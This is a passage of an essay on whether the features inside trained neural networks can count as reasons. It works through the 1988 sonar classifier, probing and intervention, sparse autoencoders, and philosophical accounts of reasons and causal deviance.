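# Whether a trained neural network's features can be explained as reasons

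## A sonar classifier trained without rules

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a skill from examples instead of written instructions. In the simplest case, a programmer collects examples with the right answer for each, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its answers mostly match. Networks trained this way can sort photographs, medical scans or sonar echoes. Researchers who look inside them often find that the answer depends on a particular property of the input, called a feature, that nobody told the network to use.

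Suppose a sonar operator says that an echo came from something metal, and when a colleague asks why, she says that the sound died away slowly. The slow decay is her reason. She might defend it, or drop it on learning that some rocks ring just as long. A network can also answer "metal", and its answer can depend on the same property of the sound. It is much less clear whether that property is the network's reason or only one of the causes of its answer. The word "because" doesn't settle this, since it can introduce a cause, as when a bridge falls because of rust, or a reason, as when a person takes an umbrella because of the forecast. Explanations in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, often use the word.

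A 1988 network that sorted sonar echoes is a good first case because it classified them well and is small enough to describe almost completely.

### How a network learns from examples

A network consists of simple, connected units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the standard arrangement, in which input units receive the material, output units carry the result, and hidden units sit in between. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a number called its weight, which may be negative. A hidden unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight on the connection, adds the products, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If two inputs have activations of 0.8 and 0.3, and their weights are 2 and −1, the total is 1.3. A common squeezing function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns that into about 0.79. All the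 units compute in much the same way, so what a network can do depends mainly on its weights.

The weights start out random, and something has to improve them. The usual method is backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out for networks with hidden layers. The network first computes its outputs for the examples. The procedure then measures the total error

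E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where y is the activation an output unit actually has, d is the activation it should have, and the sum runs over all output units and all examples. Next comes the backward pass. Starting at the output and moving down layer by layer, the procedure uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how much E would change if each weight rose a little. Every weight then takes a small step in whichever direction lowers the error:

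Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

with ε, the learning rate, fixing the size of the step. After enough sweeps through the examples, the error is usually small.

Those examples make up the training set. A network with many weights can fit its training set perfectly and still learn little that applies to other examples, so experimenters hold some examples back as a test set. The network's score on the test set shows how well it generalises.

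Hidden units are useful for tasks in which no single input is evidence for the answer by itself. Rumelhart and his co-authors gave the example of deciding whether a row of on-off inputs is symmetrical about its middle. The first input being on is no evidence either way, so a network cannot solve the task by adding up evidence from each input separately. A network with two hidden units can solve it, and theirs learned suitable weights after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns.

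In their other example, which bears more directly on features, they trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. The input was a person and a relationship, such as Colin and aunt, and the output was whoever had that relationship to the person. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone's nationality or generation. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, one hidden unit mostly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. The network also got the four remaining facts right. A programmer specifies what the output units should do, but Rumelhart and colleagues noted that the states of hidden units are "not specified by the task". They described the learning procedure as "deciding what these units should represent", but the procedure consists entirely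 of the arithmetic above.

### The cylinder and the rock

R. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski applied this method to sonar in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets* (1988). The targets were a metal cylinder and a roughly cylindrical rock on a sandy sea floor. The sonar signal was a chirp that rose in frequency. The data contained 208 echoes, 111 from angles spanning 90 degrees around the cylinder and 97 from angles spanning 180 degrees around the rock.

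The networks learned to tell echoes off a metal cylinder from echoes off a rock shaped like one, though later accounts usually call the cylinder a mine. The notes distributed with the data, in ibiblio's *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, label the cylinder M and define the letter as "mine (metal cylinder)". The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Connectionist Bench (Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks)*, the page from which most people now download the data, does the same. The data cannot show how the networks would have performed on actual mines.

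Gorman and Sejnowski turned each echo into 60 numbers between 0 and 1 and gave the networks only these numbers. Each number represents the energy in one frequency band over a particular period. Because the chirp rises in frequency, the higher bands cover later periods, so the numbers are partly a spectrum and partly a record of how the echo changed over time.

Every network had 60 input units, one per number, and two output units, one for the cylinder and one for the rock. Some networks had a hidden layer of 2, 3, 6, 12 or 24 units, while others had none and connected each input directly to each output. A network with 12 hidden units has 744 connections to adjust. Training started from random weights between −0.3 and 0.3 and ran for 300 sweeps through the training set.

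In their first series of experiments, Gorman and Sejnowski divided the echoes at random into 13 groups of 16, trained on twelve groups, tested on the thirteenth, and rotated until every group had been the test group. They ran each arrangement ten times. Some of the splits gave poor results, presumably because the test group held echoes from angles that were scarce in the training set, so they ran a second series with a balanced split. Because the data had no detailed record of angle, they approximated one by clustering the 208 echoes by similarity, then divided each cluster between training and test sets of 104 echoes each. They trained ten networks of each size on that split.

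| Hidden units | Random splits: training (%) | Random splits: test (%) | Balanced split: training (%) | Balanced split: test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4 | 77.1 | 79.3 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 96.5 | 81.9 | 96.2 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 82.0 | 98.1 | 87.6 |
| 6 | 99.7 | 83.5 | 99.4 | 89.3 |
| 12 | 99.8 | 84.7 | 99.8 | 90.4 |
| 24 | 99.8 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 89.2 |

On the balanced split, going from no hidden units to 12 cut the average number of mistakes from about 28 in 104 to about 10. Doubling the layer to 24 did not improve the result. People quote the 90.4 percent accuracy reached with 12 units, but it should be discounted slightly because the clustering ensured that most test echoes had similar echoes in the training half. On the random splits, the networks trained on nearly twice as many echoes and still did worse.

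Unlike symmetry, the sonar task can be solved without hidden units, although the first row of the table may suggest otherwise. *An optimal linear separator for the Sonar Signals Classification task* (Torres-Moreno and Gordon, 2009) showed that the data are linearly separable, which means that a single weighted sum of the 60 numbers, with a cut-off, can put every echo on the correct side. This holds for the training half, the test half and all 208 echoes together. It is more surprising for the full set than for either half, which has only 104 echoes with 60 numbers each. The networks without hidden units could therefore have classified all their training echoes correctly, and they got only 79.3 percent right because of how they were trained.

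With better training, Torres-Moreno and Gordon fitted a single unit to the training half without any errors, but it still missed 20 of the 104 test echoes. Its score of about 81 percent was better than the 73.1 percent achieved earlier without hidden units, but well below the 90.4 percent achieved with them. The hidden units therefore helped with new echoes, even though a single unit could sort the training echoes without them.

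### Comparing the networks with people

Gorman and Sejnowski also reported that three trained listeners averaged 91 percent at telling the targets apart. Nobody tested the listeners on new echoes, so their score is better compared with the networks' score on training echoes, which was 99.8 percent with 12 hidden units, than with the networks' 90.4 percent on new ones. The listeners also worked from other representations of the signals. According to the notes at ibiblio, each listener judged 100 signals drawn at random from the 208 and got between 88 and 97 percent right. The listeners may, according to the same notes, have used information in the raw signal that the 60 numbers leave out. If so, the networks did better with less information, though on echoes they had already been through 300 times.

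A more useful comparison is the nearest-neighbour method, which learns no features. It stores the training echoes, finds the stored echo closest to the new one, and copies its label. It scored 82 percent (82.7 in the notes). The networks' best result on the random splits was only slightly higher, at 84.7 percent with a standard deviation of 5.7, so much of their success there could come from the tendency of similar echoes to have the same source. The gap is wider on the balanced split.

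ARD Corporation's *Signal Feature Analysis Using Neural Networks & Psychoacoustics* (1993), a later report to the US Office of Naval Research, compared people and networks more systematically on the same kind of task. Experimenters laid hollow metal targets on the sandy bottom of a tank and asked listeners to judge each target's material (brass or steel), wall thickness and angle from the echoes. Both Navy sonar personnel and college students beat chance only on angle. Most of the backpropagation networks scored between 95 and 100 percent on all three, using signals held back from training. Those scores are somewhat inflated, because the experimenters chose when to stop training by checking performance on the same held-back signals. But the gap is too large for that to explain, so a network can depend on differences between echoes that trained listeners do not manage to use.

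### What the designers chose and what they left open

Gorman and Sejnowski guided the sonar network in several ways, so the common claim that nobody told it what to look for is only partly right. They chose the echoes and supplied the labels that divided them into cylinders and rocks. They also chose the number of layers and units, the learning rate and the measure of error. After experiments with human listeners, they settled on a format that represented each echo as 60 numbers. The data therefore reflected some human judgement about which aspects of an echo matter before training began, and training could not recover any information the format had discarded.

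Choices like these can matter a great deal. In the 1993 study, ARD Corporation also trained networks of a different design, which took in each signal as a series of short windows. For targets lying on the sand, these networks did rather well on angle but barely better than chance on material and thickness, much like the human listeners.

Gorman and Sejnowski did not specify which patterns among the 60 numbers the answer would depend on. No line of the program links high energy in some band to metal. The labels do not determine this either, as weights published by Torres-Moreno and Gordon show. They fitted one unit to the training half of the data and another to the test half, and each sorted its own half without a mistake. The two sets of weights point in quite different directions (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.4, where 1 would mean the same direction). In one frequency band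 the first unit has a weight of −1.95 and the second has +1.01, so extra energy there pushes the first towards "cylinder" and the second towards "rock". Someone who knew only the task and the score could not tell which of the two units they had.

So a network's accuracy does not determine which pattern it relies on, and Gorman and Sejnowski looked for that pattern in the hidden units. Suppose they found the pattern that made the difference when a trained network correctly classified one echo as the cylinder. The pattern helped cause the answer, much as a warm room causes a thermometer's reading. Someone might also say that the network follows a rule connecting that pattern with metal, although nobody wrote the rule and the weights do not contain it as a sentence. Someone else might say that the pattern is the network's reason for its answer, as the slow decay was the operator's reason. The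 accuracy figures would be the same under all three descriptions, so they cannot settle which of them are correct.

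## What it means for a network to use a feature

Calling slow decay a "feature" in the sonar network could mean three things. It could mean that slow decay is a measurable property of the echo. It could mean that a pattern of activity in the hidden units rises and falls with the rate of decay. Or it could mean that the network's answer depends on the decay, so that an echo that died away faster, but was otherwise the same, would get a different answer. Researchers use the word in all three ways, often in the same paper. A network uses slow decay only if its answer depends on it, and showing this takes more work than finding the decay in the echo or in the hidden units.

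### Encoding without using

A network can encode a property perfectly and still give answers that ignore it. Take a network with two inputs, the persistence p of an echo (how long it lasts) and its loudness l. Two hidden units feed a single output, and to keep the sums easy there is no squeezing function:

h₁ = p + l

h₂ = p − l

output = h₁ + h₂ = 2p

The network classifies an echo as "metal" if the output is above 1 and "rock" otherwise. An echo with p = 0.8 and l = 0.3 gives the hidden units activations of 1.1 and 0.5, so the output is 1.6 and the classification is "metal". If the same echo is louder, with l = 0.6, the activations become 1.4 and 0.2, and the output is still 1.6. Both activations changed with the loudness, which can be calculated exactly as half the difference between them, but the changes cancel in the output. Lowering the persistence to 0.4 reduces the output to 0.8,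 and the classification changes to "rock".

This network encodes both loudness and persistence but uses only persistence. Researchers often look for features by training a probe, a second and usually very simple classifier trained to predict a property from the hidden activity. A probe would find loudness here as easily as persistence.

Real networks also show this gap between what a probe can read and what the network uses. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed information about a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal activity of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They then measured how much worse BERT's predictions became. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it harmed the predictions.

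The direct test of whether a network uses a feature is an intervention, which means changing the feature on purpose and watching the output. The intervention has to change only that feature. To change loudness alone in the small network, an experimenter has to raise h₁ and lower h₂ by the same amount, and the output then doesn't change. Pushing h₁ from 1.1 to 1.4 and leaving h₂ at 0.5 raises the output to 1.9, but this doesn't show that the network uses loudness, even though h₁ responds to loudness. Those activations belong to an echo that is both louder and more persistent than the original.

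### What Gorman and Sejnowski found in the hidden units

Gorman and Sejnowski examined what the hidden units of their trained sonar networks responded to, and traced specific features of the signal to patterns in the weights between the input and the hidden units. Wisniewski and colleagues (2013), who trained networks on echoes to study how dolphins recognise objects, describe these features as similar to those human listeners reported using. If so, backpropagation had produced hidden units that respond to properties of an echo a listener might mention when asked how she identified the object.

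Gorman and Sejnowski found, though, that a single hidden unit is "capable of encoding multiple features and even multiple strategies simultaneously". They granted that it is attractive to think of each hidden unit as extracting a single feature, but these features were not split up among the units in that way. The same unit could presumably help to pick out some echoes by one property and other echoes by another.

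The error that backpropagation reduces depends only on the outputs, so nothing in the procedure favours hidden units that a person could label. Both hidden units in the small network above mix persistence with loudness, and the network still works well. There may therefore be no short description of what a unit detects, even when the question of whether the network's output depends on persistence has a definite answer.

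ARD Corporation's *Signal Feature Analysis Using Neural Networks & Psychoacoustics* describes a more systematic attempt to match hidden units with listeners. The experimenters recorded which sounds the best Navy listeners confused with each other, then arranged the sounds in a space so that those often confused lay close together. They took each axis of this space to reflect a strategy for telling sounds apart. They then looked for hidden units whose activation ordered the sounds as one of the axes did, and found at least two for every axis. One axis separated targets at 90 degrees to the sonar beam from the others by a large transient (a short burst of energy), and the matching hidden units also responded to the transient. The experimenters had also struck the same targets in air and recorded the ringing. For these recordings, both the listeners' judgments and the activations of two hidden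 units depended on how fast the ringing died away.

A few hidden units would probably have lined up with an axis by chance, because each set contained only twelve classes of sound (two materials, two thicknesses, and three angles or three kinds of striker) and the experimenters had many units to choose from. They also examined the weights of the matching units and fed in signals of different classes. This is good evidence of what made those units respond, but much weaker evidence of how far the networks' answers depended on them.

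How fast a sound dies away is closely related to how widely its frequencies spread. The axis that matched the decay units also matched two units that responded to this spread, in networks trained on frequency information. We therefore cannot tell from the correlation whether the listeners relied on decay or on frequency spread.

### Whether the features come from the designers

Verschure, in *Connectionist explanation*, argued that features found in this way mostly reflect how the designers had already described the task. His main example is NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained to pronounce English text. The input is a letter with its three neighbours on each side. The output is a set of articulatory features, such as "labial" or "voiced", that describes the sound to make. After training, Sejnowski and Rosenberg grouped inputs by the hidden activity they produced, and the groups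 fell into vowels and consonants. No unit stood for "vowel" or "consonant", so the network seemed to have found this distinction by itself.

Verschure sorted Sejnowski and Rosenberg's alphabetical list of sounds and their codes into vowels and consonants. The articulatory features that code about 95 percent of the vowels code only about 5 percent of the consonants, and vice versa. "Voiced", for example, occurs in the codes of 21 consonants and one vowel. The split was therefore present in the target outputs before training began, and a network that learned to produce those outputs would almost certainly have learned the split too.

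Verschure's other demonstration is less convincing. He built a memory of eight units to model Donald Duck remembering his three nephews, each represented by a pattern of eight values of +1 or −1. After 150 rounds of learning, he calculated the eigenvectors of the table of weights, which are roughly the basic patterns that make it up. Three eigenvectors accounted for all the variance (76, 19 and 5 percent), and they were the patterns for the three nephews. He took this to show that the weights contain only what the designer put in.

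But his choice of patterns more or less guaranteed the result. The nephews' patterns are orthogonal, which means that multiplying any two of them entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. When patterns are orthogonal, the usual learning rules for a memory like this make the patterns themselves eigenvectors. If the patterns had overlapped, the eigenvectors would generally have been blends that matched none of the nephews.

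Verschure used the sonar network as a contrast. Its inputs are measured energies, which are not based on categories like the articulatory features, and its hidden units were hard to label. He thought these two facts were connected, and summarized his view as "no symbols, no subsymbols", meaning that a researcher can find meaningful labels inside a network only if its designers had already described the task in such terms.

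That overstates what went wrong. The labels that he says failed, "rock" and "metal cylinder", are names for the network's answers. A hidden unit that matched either one would have solved the whole task alone. Gorman and Sejnowski did find features they could describe, but they had difficulty assigning them to individual hidden units. Human judgement also shaped the input, since they settled on its format after experiments with listeners.

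The objection fits some later sonar work better. Wisniewski and colleagues trained 20 networks to tell wooden, copper and ceramic objects apart from series of 18 echoes. They concluded from the weights that the networks depended on a combination of frequency and amplitude. But all 40 inputs were measurements of frequency or amplitude (one of each for every echo, plus their means and standard deviations over the series), so the networks had nothing else to depend on. The weights could still show which measurements counted for more, but only roughly, because a large weight into a hidden unit makes little difference if that unit hardly affects the output.

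If Verschure's explanation of the sonar case were right, a network trained on a wholly symbolic task ought to be easy to label. *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes a network that Berkeley and his colleagues trained on 576 short logical arguments. It had ten hidden units and had to identify each argument's type and whether it was valid. The activation of one hidden unit formed three neat clusters, around 0.03, 0.11 and 0.82, with 192 arguments in each. The clusters corresponded exactly to the connectives "or", "if ... then" and "not both ... and". They reflect the designers' coding, since two of the input units carried the connective.

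Many of the other hidden units were harder to label. One stayed near zero for 456 of the arguments, and for the others its activation reflected several things at once, including relations between letters in the premises and the conclusion. A symbolic description of the task therefore made it possible to label some units, but many still responded to a mix of properties.

Berkeley's network also departed from its designers' description in one respect. All the valid arguments of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" produced the same combination of activation levels across the hidden units, and the conditions behind that combination nearly matched the textbook rule. But the network was not sensitive to whether B and the conclusion were both negated or both unnegated, because the limited range of training examples made that check unnecessary. Someone who inferred the network's features from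 the textbook rule would have credited it with a feature it did not use.

The family-tree network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained is a harder case for Verschure. Its hidden units came to track nationality, generation and branch of the family, although the coding of the individual examples marked none of these. The information came from the facts taken together. Rumelhart and colleagues knew about the generations because they had drawn up the trees, but they supplied only a set of facts, not a list of features.

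What about features that surprise the designers? Verschure allowed that analysing a network can turn up "unexpected" regularities. He replied that this only means the designers did not know exactly which regularities they had put in, and that they would have done better to analyse their own data. (He added that any introductory phonetics book covers vowels and consonants.)

He is right that a network's information about its task has to come from somewhere, and the examples are the obvious source. But with this reply he gives up much of the original objection. The designers cannot have included a regularity they did not know about in their description of the task. And analysing the data would not reveal which of its many regularities a particular network depends on. Torres-Moreno and Gordon's two single units, for example, relied on quite different patterns in the sonar echoes.

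The dispute over NETtalk was about where a feature came from, which is a separate question from whether the network uses it. Sejnowski and Rosenberg showed that vowels and consonants produce different hidden activity, and Verschure showed why. To find out whether NETtalk's pronunciation depends on this difference, someone would have to alter the hidden activity and see what sounds come out.

### Polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders

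Researchers now call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who looked only at its response to Korean would give it a misleading label.

One explanation is that networks encode more features than they have units. Each feature then corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations across many units, and different directions share the same units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can happen in tiny networks trained to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time,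 but kept all five when each was rarely active, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping directions cause errors mainly when several features are active at once, which seldom happens when each feature is rare.

If features are directions, looking at single units is the wrong way to find them. The most common alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity of the first. It takes the list of activations x, converts it into a much longer list f in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

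f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W, V, b and c are numbers that training adjusts in order to lower

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is large when the rebuilt activity is inaccurate. The second is large when many entries of f are active, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of f is a candidate feature, and the matching column of V is its direction. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

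That formula does not include the original network's output. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find directions that can describe the internal activity using only a few at a time, so its features are evidence of what the network encodes. A sparse autoencoder trained on the small network with persistence and loudness might well return loudness as a feature, even though the network's answer never depends on it.

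### How far to trust a recovered feature

Researchers test whether a network uses a recovered feature by changing the feature and observing the output. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that was active for text and images about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

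This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the model ordinarily uses the feature, because no ordinary text activates it nearly as strongly. Removing the feature is more informative. The experimenter sets it to zero in a case where it is active, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the answer changes. But if either of two features is enough for the answer, removing one changes nothing, even though the answer depends on the pair.

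Interventions on the input have a different problem, which the struck-metal recordings illustrate. Making a sound die away faster also tends to spread its frequencies more widely, so if a network's answer then changes, the experimenter still has to work out which change caused it.

There is also some doubt about whether a sparse autoencoder's list of features belongs to the network at all. If it does, a second autoencoder trained on the same network should produce much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random initial weights. With about 131,000 features from one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent were shared between runs. They found the same pattern in several layers of three language models and with two collections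 of text. Autoencoders trained with a penalty like the one above depended less on the initial weights than those of a more recent design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the others to zero.

The language model was identical each time, so the differences between the lists cannot come from differences in what the model uses. Some of the mismatch may be fairly harmless, as when one run splits a feature that another keeps whole. Even so, Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the list as one useful way of dividing up the activity, not as an inventory of the features the model truly uses. That seems right, since the activity of the small network can be described completely either as h₁ and h₂ or as persistence and loudness. Intervening on an unshared feature still shows that the output depends on that direction in the network's activity, but another run might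 have divided the same activity differently.

An easily interpreted feature is not necessarily one that the model learned, either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models with random, untrained weights. By an automated measure, the features were about as interpretable as those from trained models. An untrained model has no skill for its features to contribute to, so they probably reflect patterns in the text that survive passing through random weights. Verschure made a similar complaint about the vowels and consonants in NETtalk, except that here no designer had coded the patterns. Someone who finds a clearly interpretable feature in a trained model therefore still has to change it and see whether the model's answers change.

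## What it would take for a feature to be a reason

If shortening the decay of a sonar echo changes a network's answer from "metal" to "rock", then slow decay helps cause the answer "metal". Whether slow decay is also the network's reason for that answer depends on what a reason is, and philosophers use the word in several senses.

### Kinds of reason

Anna looks out of her window, sees black clouds, concludes that it will rain and takes an umbrella. The clouds are a normative reason for her conclusion, which means that they count in favour of it, and they would do so even if she had not seen them. A motivating reason is a consideration in the light of which someone believes or does something, so the clouds are also Anna's motivating reason if she drew her conclusion from them. If she had mistaken factory smoke for clouds, she would have had a motivating reason to expect rain but no normative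 one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates both from explanatory reasons. An explanatory reason explains what someone did but need not count in favour of it, even in that person's eyes. Othello's jealousy explains why he kills Desdemona, but he thinks her supposed infidelity justifies the killing. Anna's anxious temperament might explain why she expects rain whenever she sees a cloud, though she would never offer it as evidence about the weather. In this broad sense, any cause of an answer, including slow decay, can be a reason for it.

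Jonathan Dancy, whom the entry quotes, thinks that "normative" and "motivating" mark two questions about reasons, not two sorts of thing. In Anna's case, the answer to both questions is the clouds. She was moved by a fact about the sky rather than a fact about her own mind, since she would say "there are black clouds" and not "I believe there are black clouds". By that standard, the network's reason, if it has one, is the slow decay of the echo. The hidden activity that tracks the decay is only how the decay affects the network's answer.

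Reasons for belief also differ from reasons for action. The clouds are a reason to believe that it will rain because they are evidence of rain. Anna's dislike of getting wet is a reason to take the umbrella, but it is not evidence that it will rain. A classifier's answer is more like a belief than an act, though its users can let practical reasons affect it. A navy worried about missing a mine might set the cut-off so low that faint signs of metal raise the alarm. The danger of missing a mine is a good reason to raise the alarm, but it is not evidence that the object is metal. Someone who asks whether slow decay is the network's reason for answering "metal" is asking about evidence.

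### Outweighing and undercutting

Reasons for belief vary in strength, and they combine. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, compare them to forces. Black clouds and a forecast of rain together push harder towards expecting rain than either does alone. New information can also defeat a reason, and Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes two ways this can happen. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. An undercutting defeater removes the reason's support for the conclusion without giving any reason to think the conclusion false. In his example of undercutting, an ornithologist, Herbert, reports that not all swans are white, and then a reliable friend warns that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert may still be right by accident, but his report is no longer a reason to believe that not all swans are white.

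If Anna hears a reliable forecast of a dry day, she has a rebutting defeater, which outweighs the evidence of the clouds if it is strong enough. If she learns instead that her new window has a dark tint, she has an undercutting defeater, because the sky would look black through the window in any weather.

Some made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose it rains on one day in five, so the odds of rain are 1 to 4. If the sky is eight times as likely to look black on a rainy day as on a dry one, seeing a black sky multiplies the odds by eight, to 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67 percent. Suppose also that a forecast of dry weather is six times as likely on a dry day as on a rainy one, whatever the sky looks like. Hearing that forecast divides the odds by six, to 1 to 3, or 25 percent. Learning that the glass is tinted instead replaces the factor of eight with a factor of one, so the odds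 return to 1 to 4, or 20 percent. The two probabilities are close, but the black sky remains evidence of rain only in the forecast case.

Opposing reasons can also be equally strong. Pollock imagines someone in a windowless room who hears from one reliable person that it is raining and from another that it is not. He thinks the listener should believe neither claim.

In a network that only adds up weighted inputs, one feature can outweigh another but cannot undercut it. Let s be how slowly an echo dies away and r how much the recording equipment reverberates, both between 0 and 1. Heavy reverberation makes every echo die away slowly, so it should cancel the evidence for metal that s provides. In the sum 2s − 2r, however, reverberation subtracts the same amount whatever s is, so it counts against metal even when an echo stops at once. A hidden unit that computes ReLU(s − r) avoids this. Its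 activation equals s when there is no reverberation. With full reverberation it is zero whatever s is, so the answer depends on the other features.

### Four things "the network has a reason" could mean

The weakest claim, the cause reading, is that the feature helps to produce the output. The experimenter who changed the decay has already found the evidence for this. A feature can cause the output without having anything to do with metal. If the people recording the echoes had turned up the amplifier for the cylinder, a network might have learned to use loudness. Loudness would then cause its answers, but it wouldn't help the network classify echoes recorded at another setting.

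On the evidence reading, the claim means that the feature is good evidence for the output, and so a normative reason. To test this, one would study echoes rather than the network, counting how often slow decay goes with metal in new recordings, preferably with many different objects and sea floors. Gorman and Sejnowski's echoes came from one cylinder and one rock, so they could show only that slow decay distinguishes those two objects. A feature can be excellent evidence and still make no difference to a particular network's answer.

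A network might also use a feature that happens to be good evidence without using it because it is good evidence. The responsiveness reading excludes this, because it is the claim that the network responds to the feature because it is evidence, and adjusts when other evidence outweighs or undercuts it. To test for outweighing, an experimenter could take echoes with slow decay, strengthen any other features that point to rock, and see whether the network's answer changes. The sonar network would probably pass some of these tests, because its outputs depend on weighted sums over all the hidden units. To test for undercutting, she could add signs that the slow decay comes from the recording equipment and see whether the decay stops affecting the answer. The network could pass only if the 60 input numbers contained such signs, and it would be unlikely to pass unless some training echoes had contained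 them too.

A trained network with fixed weights also cannot take account of a later discovery. If someone finds that the recorder was faulty, the operator can drop her reason, but the network will keep giving the same answers to the same 60 numbers until someone retrains it. Even then, the training procedure makes the adjustment, not the network.

Under the reason-giving reading, a feature is a reason only if the system can cite it as its reason, defend it and withdraw it. The sonar network fails this test, since it has two output units and no way to cite anything. Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who tie having reasons to the practice of giving and asking for them, would think this failure important. But people sometimes have reasons that they could not state. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a vain person who chooses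 a shop because it has a mirror, without being aware that this is why. So a system's inability to cite a reason does not by itself show that it has none.

Philosophers disagree along similar lines about what it is for a person to believe something for a reason. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists four accounts: the reason causes the belief; it seems to the person to be a good reason; the person would tend to give up the belief on losing the reason; or the person would cite it in defence of the belief. The sonar network could easily satisfy the third account. If an experimenter removes the slow decay and the answer changes, the network has in a sense given up its answer on losing its reason. But the same experiment supports the cause reading, so the third account may be too easy for a network to satisfy.

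### Why causing the answer is not enough

Donald Davidson argued in an influential 1963 essay that reasons explain actions by causing them. He took a reason for acting to be a desire (or something like one) paired with a belief about how to satisfy it. His main argument was that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose Anna has noticed the clouds but also knows that a friend wants the umbrella back. Both facts favour taking it. If she takes it only to return it, something must make that true, and the obvious candidate is that the thought of her friend, rather than the thought of rain, caused her to take it.

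The same argument applies to belief. An operator may know of several signs of metal but base her conclusion on only one. It seems we have to say which sign affected her conclusion in order to say which was her reason.

Keith Lehrer uses the case of a superstitious lawyer to argue that a reason need not cause the belief it supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a lawyer who believes his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. He later finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion and sees that it is sound, but the crimes are so grisly that the argument alone could not have persuaded him. Lehrer thinks the argument could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman finds this unconvincing if the belief depends on the cards alone, and I think most readers will agree with Goldman.

 

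Causing is not sufficient either, as Davidson himself saw. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief were reasons for letting go, and they caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go for those reasons. Philosophers call this kind of route from reason to result a deviant causal chain, and Davidson despaired of saying in general how it differs from the right kind.

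In an example from Alvin Plantinga, which the Encyclopedia entry quotes, he suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his evidence for that belief.

A network can have the same problem. Imagine a badly written sonar program in which a very slow decay pushes one hidden unit's total beyond the largest number the computer can store. The outputs become unusable, and the program falls back on the first category in its list, which happens to be "cylinder". If an experimenter shortens the decay, the overflow disappears and the answer changes, so the answer depends on the decay. If slow decay is also good evidence of metal, the cause reading and the evidence reading are both true, but the program would have answered "rock" if the programmer had typed the list in the other order. The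 responsiveness reading is false, because no amount of evidence for rock would change the answer after the overflow.

The Encyclopedia entry describes three attempts to exclude deviant chains. Kevin McCain requires a reason to be a direct cause of the belief, which excludes Sylvia's case because the scald and the pain come in between. His requirement does not help much with the sonar program, where the path from the hidden unit to the answer is about equally short whether the arithmetic works or overflows. It also creates a problem for ordinary reasoning. If someone infers q from p and then t from q, her belief in t depends on p, but McCain's definition does not count p among her reasons for believing t.

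Ru Ye adds a different condition, that the reason must cause the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. This rules out the Sylvia case, since nobody thinks that seeing Sylvia supports a belief about a sore leg. But it is hard to find anything in the sonar network that amounts to a belief that one thing supports another. Its weights make slow decay count towards "metal", but the faulty fallback does that too.

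John Turri requires that the causing manifest the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of taking experience at face value. The fallback is also a stable habit of the program, so we need a way to distinguish it from the habits that training produced. The obvious difference is how they arose. Training adjusted the weights according to how well they sorted echoes, while the order of the list had nothing to do with echoes.

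### Dretske's argument from learning

Fred Dretske made this kind of history central in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He wanted to show that what a mental state is about can help explain what it does, against the worry that beliefs might cause behaviour by their physical properties alone. In a passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, he compares this to a brick that breaks a window, where the brick's having been made in Hoboken makes no difference. The worry is just as natural for a network, since a computer multiplies an activation by a weight in the same way whatever the activation indicates.

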